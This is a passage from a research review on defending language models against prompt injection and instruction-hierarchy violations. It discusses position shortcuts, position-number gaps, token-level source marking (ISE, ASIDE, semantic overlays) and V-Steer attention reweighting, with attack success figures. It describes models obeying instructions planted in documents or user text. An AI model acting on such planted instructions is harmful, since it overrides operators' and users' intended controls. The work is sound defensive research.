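These results don't establish that the model had learned to go by an instruction's role rather than its position, because the system message in all of these prompts consisted only of the key instruction, which was therefore always near the start of the text. Real system messages often begin with something else, such as "You are an AI assistant" or background information.

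When the researchers put general sentences of this kind before the key instruction, the model resisted far fewer attacks. Putting the same sentences after it usually did much less harm. In a simpler test, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether the user's text contained a password, but the text was designed to make the model start with a different word. The model got every case right with no added sentences, but fewer than half right after the first few were added before the key instruction. Adding more lowered the score more gradually.

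Added sentences also bring new instructions, which might compete with the key one, so the researchers tried two other changes. First, they inserted tokens with almost no content. Then they left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers, so that the model processed the key instruction as if it were farther from the start. Both changes made the model gradually stop treating the key instruction as an instruction. The second is especially good evidence that position itself matters, because the words and role tags stayed exactly the same.

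Training had replaced one shortcut with another. The model no longer followed the user's instruction just because of its type, but whether it followed the system's instruction depended on that instruction being near the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that after their initial training, models mark the first few tokens strongly, while role markers give a weaker signal because they are rare in that training data. This fits the role probe's finding on gpt-oss-20b, where untagged text at the beginning looked like a system message. We can't tell if fine-tuning created the shortcut in Llama or brought out an existing bias, because the original model failed nearly all the attack tests.

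### A gap in the position numbers

Adding training examples with neutral text before the key instruction also reduced this problem. But Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time would never end, because training could produce new ones that nobody has tested for. They instead made the difference between the roles easier to detect.

Normally, a model numbers its tokens in an unbroken sequence. The researchers left a gap between the system message and the user message:

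> first user position = last system position + 1 + gap

The paper's example is a 13-token prompt with the system message "Extract verbs from input" and a user message that begins with "Translate". A gap of 512 changes the position numbers as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Usual positions | Positions with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0 | 0 |
| Markers that open the system message | 1–3 | 1–3 |
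| "Extract verbs from input" | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| Marker that ends the system message | 8 | 8 |
| Markers that open the user message | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 524 |

"Extract" and "Translate" are now 520 positions apart instead of 8. Distances within each message stay the same, so the model can still process the word order normally. The gap adds no tokens to the prompt, and the model learns to use it during fine-tuning. Of the five gap sizes tested, 512 performed best in validation for Llama 3 8B and 256 for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

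The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that included the gap. Both used the first training set, without swapped examples.

| Test set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text, set 1 | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Protected text, set 2 | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Protected text, set 3 | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Access check | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

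The gap helped most on the third set. But on Llama, swapped examples without a gap did considerably better on the last two sets, at 96% and 72%. The gap therefore works less well against the task-type shortcut than better data does.

To test the effect of closeness to the start, the researchers trained both models on the data with swapped examples and again put general sentences before the key instruction. For both models, the versions with a gap did better than ordinary fine-tuning on every set of attacks. Training the role markers more heavily had only a limited effect. On harmless inputs, the gap lowered Llama's accuracy at judging passwords only slightly, from 98% after ordinary fine-tuning to between 96% and 97%, and Gemma scored 100% either way.

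Of the training methods described here, only this one was tested by moving the key instruction and measuring the effect. But the prompts were short, and the model had to treat all user text as data. A general assistant has to follow most of what users write and ignore only the parts that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction.

A fixed gap may also be less useful in a long conversation. With a gap of 512 and a ten-token user message, the end of the system message is about 520 positions from the end of the user message. In a longer prompt, some of the user's own text could be 600 positions back, farther than the system message was in the first prompt, so the model can't identify the system message by distance alone. The method was also designed for two blocks of text, while a real conversation has many user messages and tool results.

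### Marking the source of every token

Role tags mark only where a message begins and ends. Several designs, like the position gap, give the model information about the source at every token in the message. Instructional segment embeddings (ISE) add a learned set of numbers for the role to each token's initial representation. Wang and colleagues note that ISE did well in standard attack tests and suggest using their own tests to measure how well it separates roles. ASIDE instead rotates the initial representations of data tokens, so the same word gets a different initial representation in a document than in an instruction.

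*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) compares published results for ASIDE and ISE with a newer method. ASIDE lowered the success rate of one set of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 49.9% to 36.6%, and ISE did better than ASIDE against direct attacks on Qwen3. These results don't measure how either design performs when an instruction moves within the text.

Penman's method leaves the original model unchanged. The software that runs the model marks a passage, such as a retrieved web page, and small trained networks then adjust the hidden states of the tokens in that passage:

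> new hidden state = old hidden state + learned adjustment

The adjustment happens only at the marked positions, in every layer except the first. Anyone can type a label or a delimiter, but nothing an outsider writes can create or remove the mark. For passages with a planted instruction, the training target was the original model's reply to the same passage without the instruction. Other examples taught the model to keep answering normally and to quote marked text accurately.

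The main test put an extra question either in the trusted instructions, where a model should answer it, or in the document, where a model should ignore it. With the document marked, Qwen3.5-9B answered 1.2% of the questions planted in documents, down from 71.7%. It still answered about 93% of those in the instructions, as before.

Penman also fine-tuned copies of the model itself on the same data. These copies ignored nearly all of the planted questions too, but answered only 64% to 80% of the questions in the trusted instructions. As in Wang and colleagues' override test, the models had partly learned to ignore a kind of text regardless of its source. A much simpler adjustment, which adds the same numbers to every marked token in a given layer, worked almost as well as Penman's networks on this test. This suggests that marking the right tokens matters more than the complexity of the adjustment.

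The mark means only that the model should not carry out instructions in a passage. It doesn't rank the operator's instructions above the user's, so it can't settle a conflict when both have a right to give instructions. It also doesn't stop a model from believing false statements in a marked passage. An attacker who could optimize against the model's internal values still succeeded in 72% of 50 test cases before further training and 14% after it.

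### Changing the influence of an instruction

V-Steer, a method from Zeng, Lee and colleagues' *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), changes how strongly each instruction affects the reply while the model is running. It first measures how much each instruction contributes to the first token of the reply through each head, one of a layer's several sets of attention weights. In heads where the lower-ranking instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the information from the higher-ranking instruction by 3.5 and the information from the lower-ranking one by 0.25.

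Suppose a head gives the system's instruction a weight of 0.3 and the user's a weight of 0.6. After the change, their effective weights are 1.05 and 0.15. The method makes this change once, before the model starts writing, and slows generation by about 1%.

In short conflicts between system and user messages, V-Steer raised the share of replies that followed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. On *IHEval*, models using V-Steer and a prompt that stated the ranking did as well as or slightly better than trained versions of the same models in three of four cases.

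It can also make a model worse at other tasks. A simpler version, which strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%. When it weakened the user message less, MMLU accuracy was 64.2% and the model followed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts. When the instructions were compatible, the standard version lowered the average *IHEval* score by 2 points but the two safety scores by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

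With V-Steer, the software has to specify which instruction to strengthen, so the model doesn't learn a ranking. To counteract models' bias toward sources with social authority, Zeng and colleagues also used it to favor the less authoritative of two sources in a user message, such as an intern over a CEO. The share of replies that followed the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. Position should matter less when the software specifies which words to strengthen, but the main results don't separate conflicts by the order of the instructions. Unlike the attention corrections for finding facts, V-Steer doesn't estimate how much of an instruction's influence comes from its position.

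### Evidence from longer contexts

In short prompts, training has clearly reduced the tendency to follow a later user message over an earlier system message. Training can also teach a model more than a preference for instructions near the start. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the instruction hierarchy, and in *WhoWins* those models followed a policy in a late developer message far more often than the same policy with only a label. But Llama depends on instructions being close to the start, which shows that a model can do well on ordinary conflict tests and still fail when an operator adds an introduction to the system message.

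This matters more in a long context, where a policy may be deep inside a system message or a developer may repeat it many turns later. Of the training studies described here, only Wang and colleagues' reports results for the same conflict with the key instruction in different positions. Higher scores on multi-turn conflicts don't show whether position matters, because the system message was still at the beginning.

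Penman's test of long prompts covers part of this question. Each of 200 questions came with a passage containing the answer, placed among other passages in prompts of about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The position of that passage varied across questions. The table shows the share of correct answers when the software marked none of the passages, all except the one with the answer, or all of them.

| Prompt length in tokens | No passages marked | All except the answer marked | All passages marked |
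|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| 8,000 | 86.5% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| 16,000 | 85.0% | 84.5% | 77.0% |
| 32,000 | 80.0% | 77.5% | 71.5% |

Marking the other passages had no detectable effect on whether the model found the answer, however much marked text came before it. Marking every passage, as an operator who distrusts all retrieved text would do, lowered accuracy by 8 points at 16,000 tokens and 8.5 at 32,000. In some failures, the model answered with a sentence from the wrong passage. The training prompts were all much shorter than this, so Penman suggests training on longer documents next. The test contained no planted or conflicting instructions, so it measures whether the model can still use marked text, not whether it would ignore an instruction at every depth.
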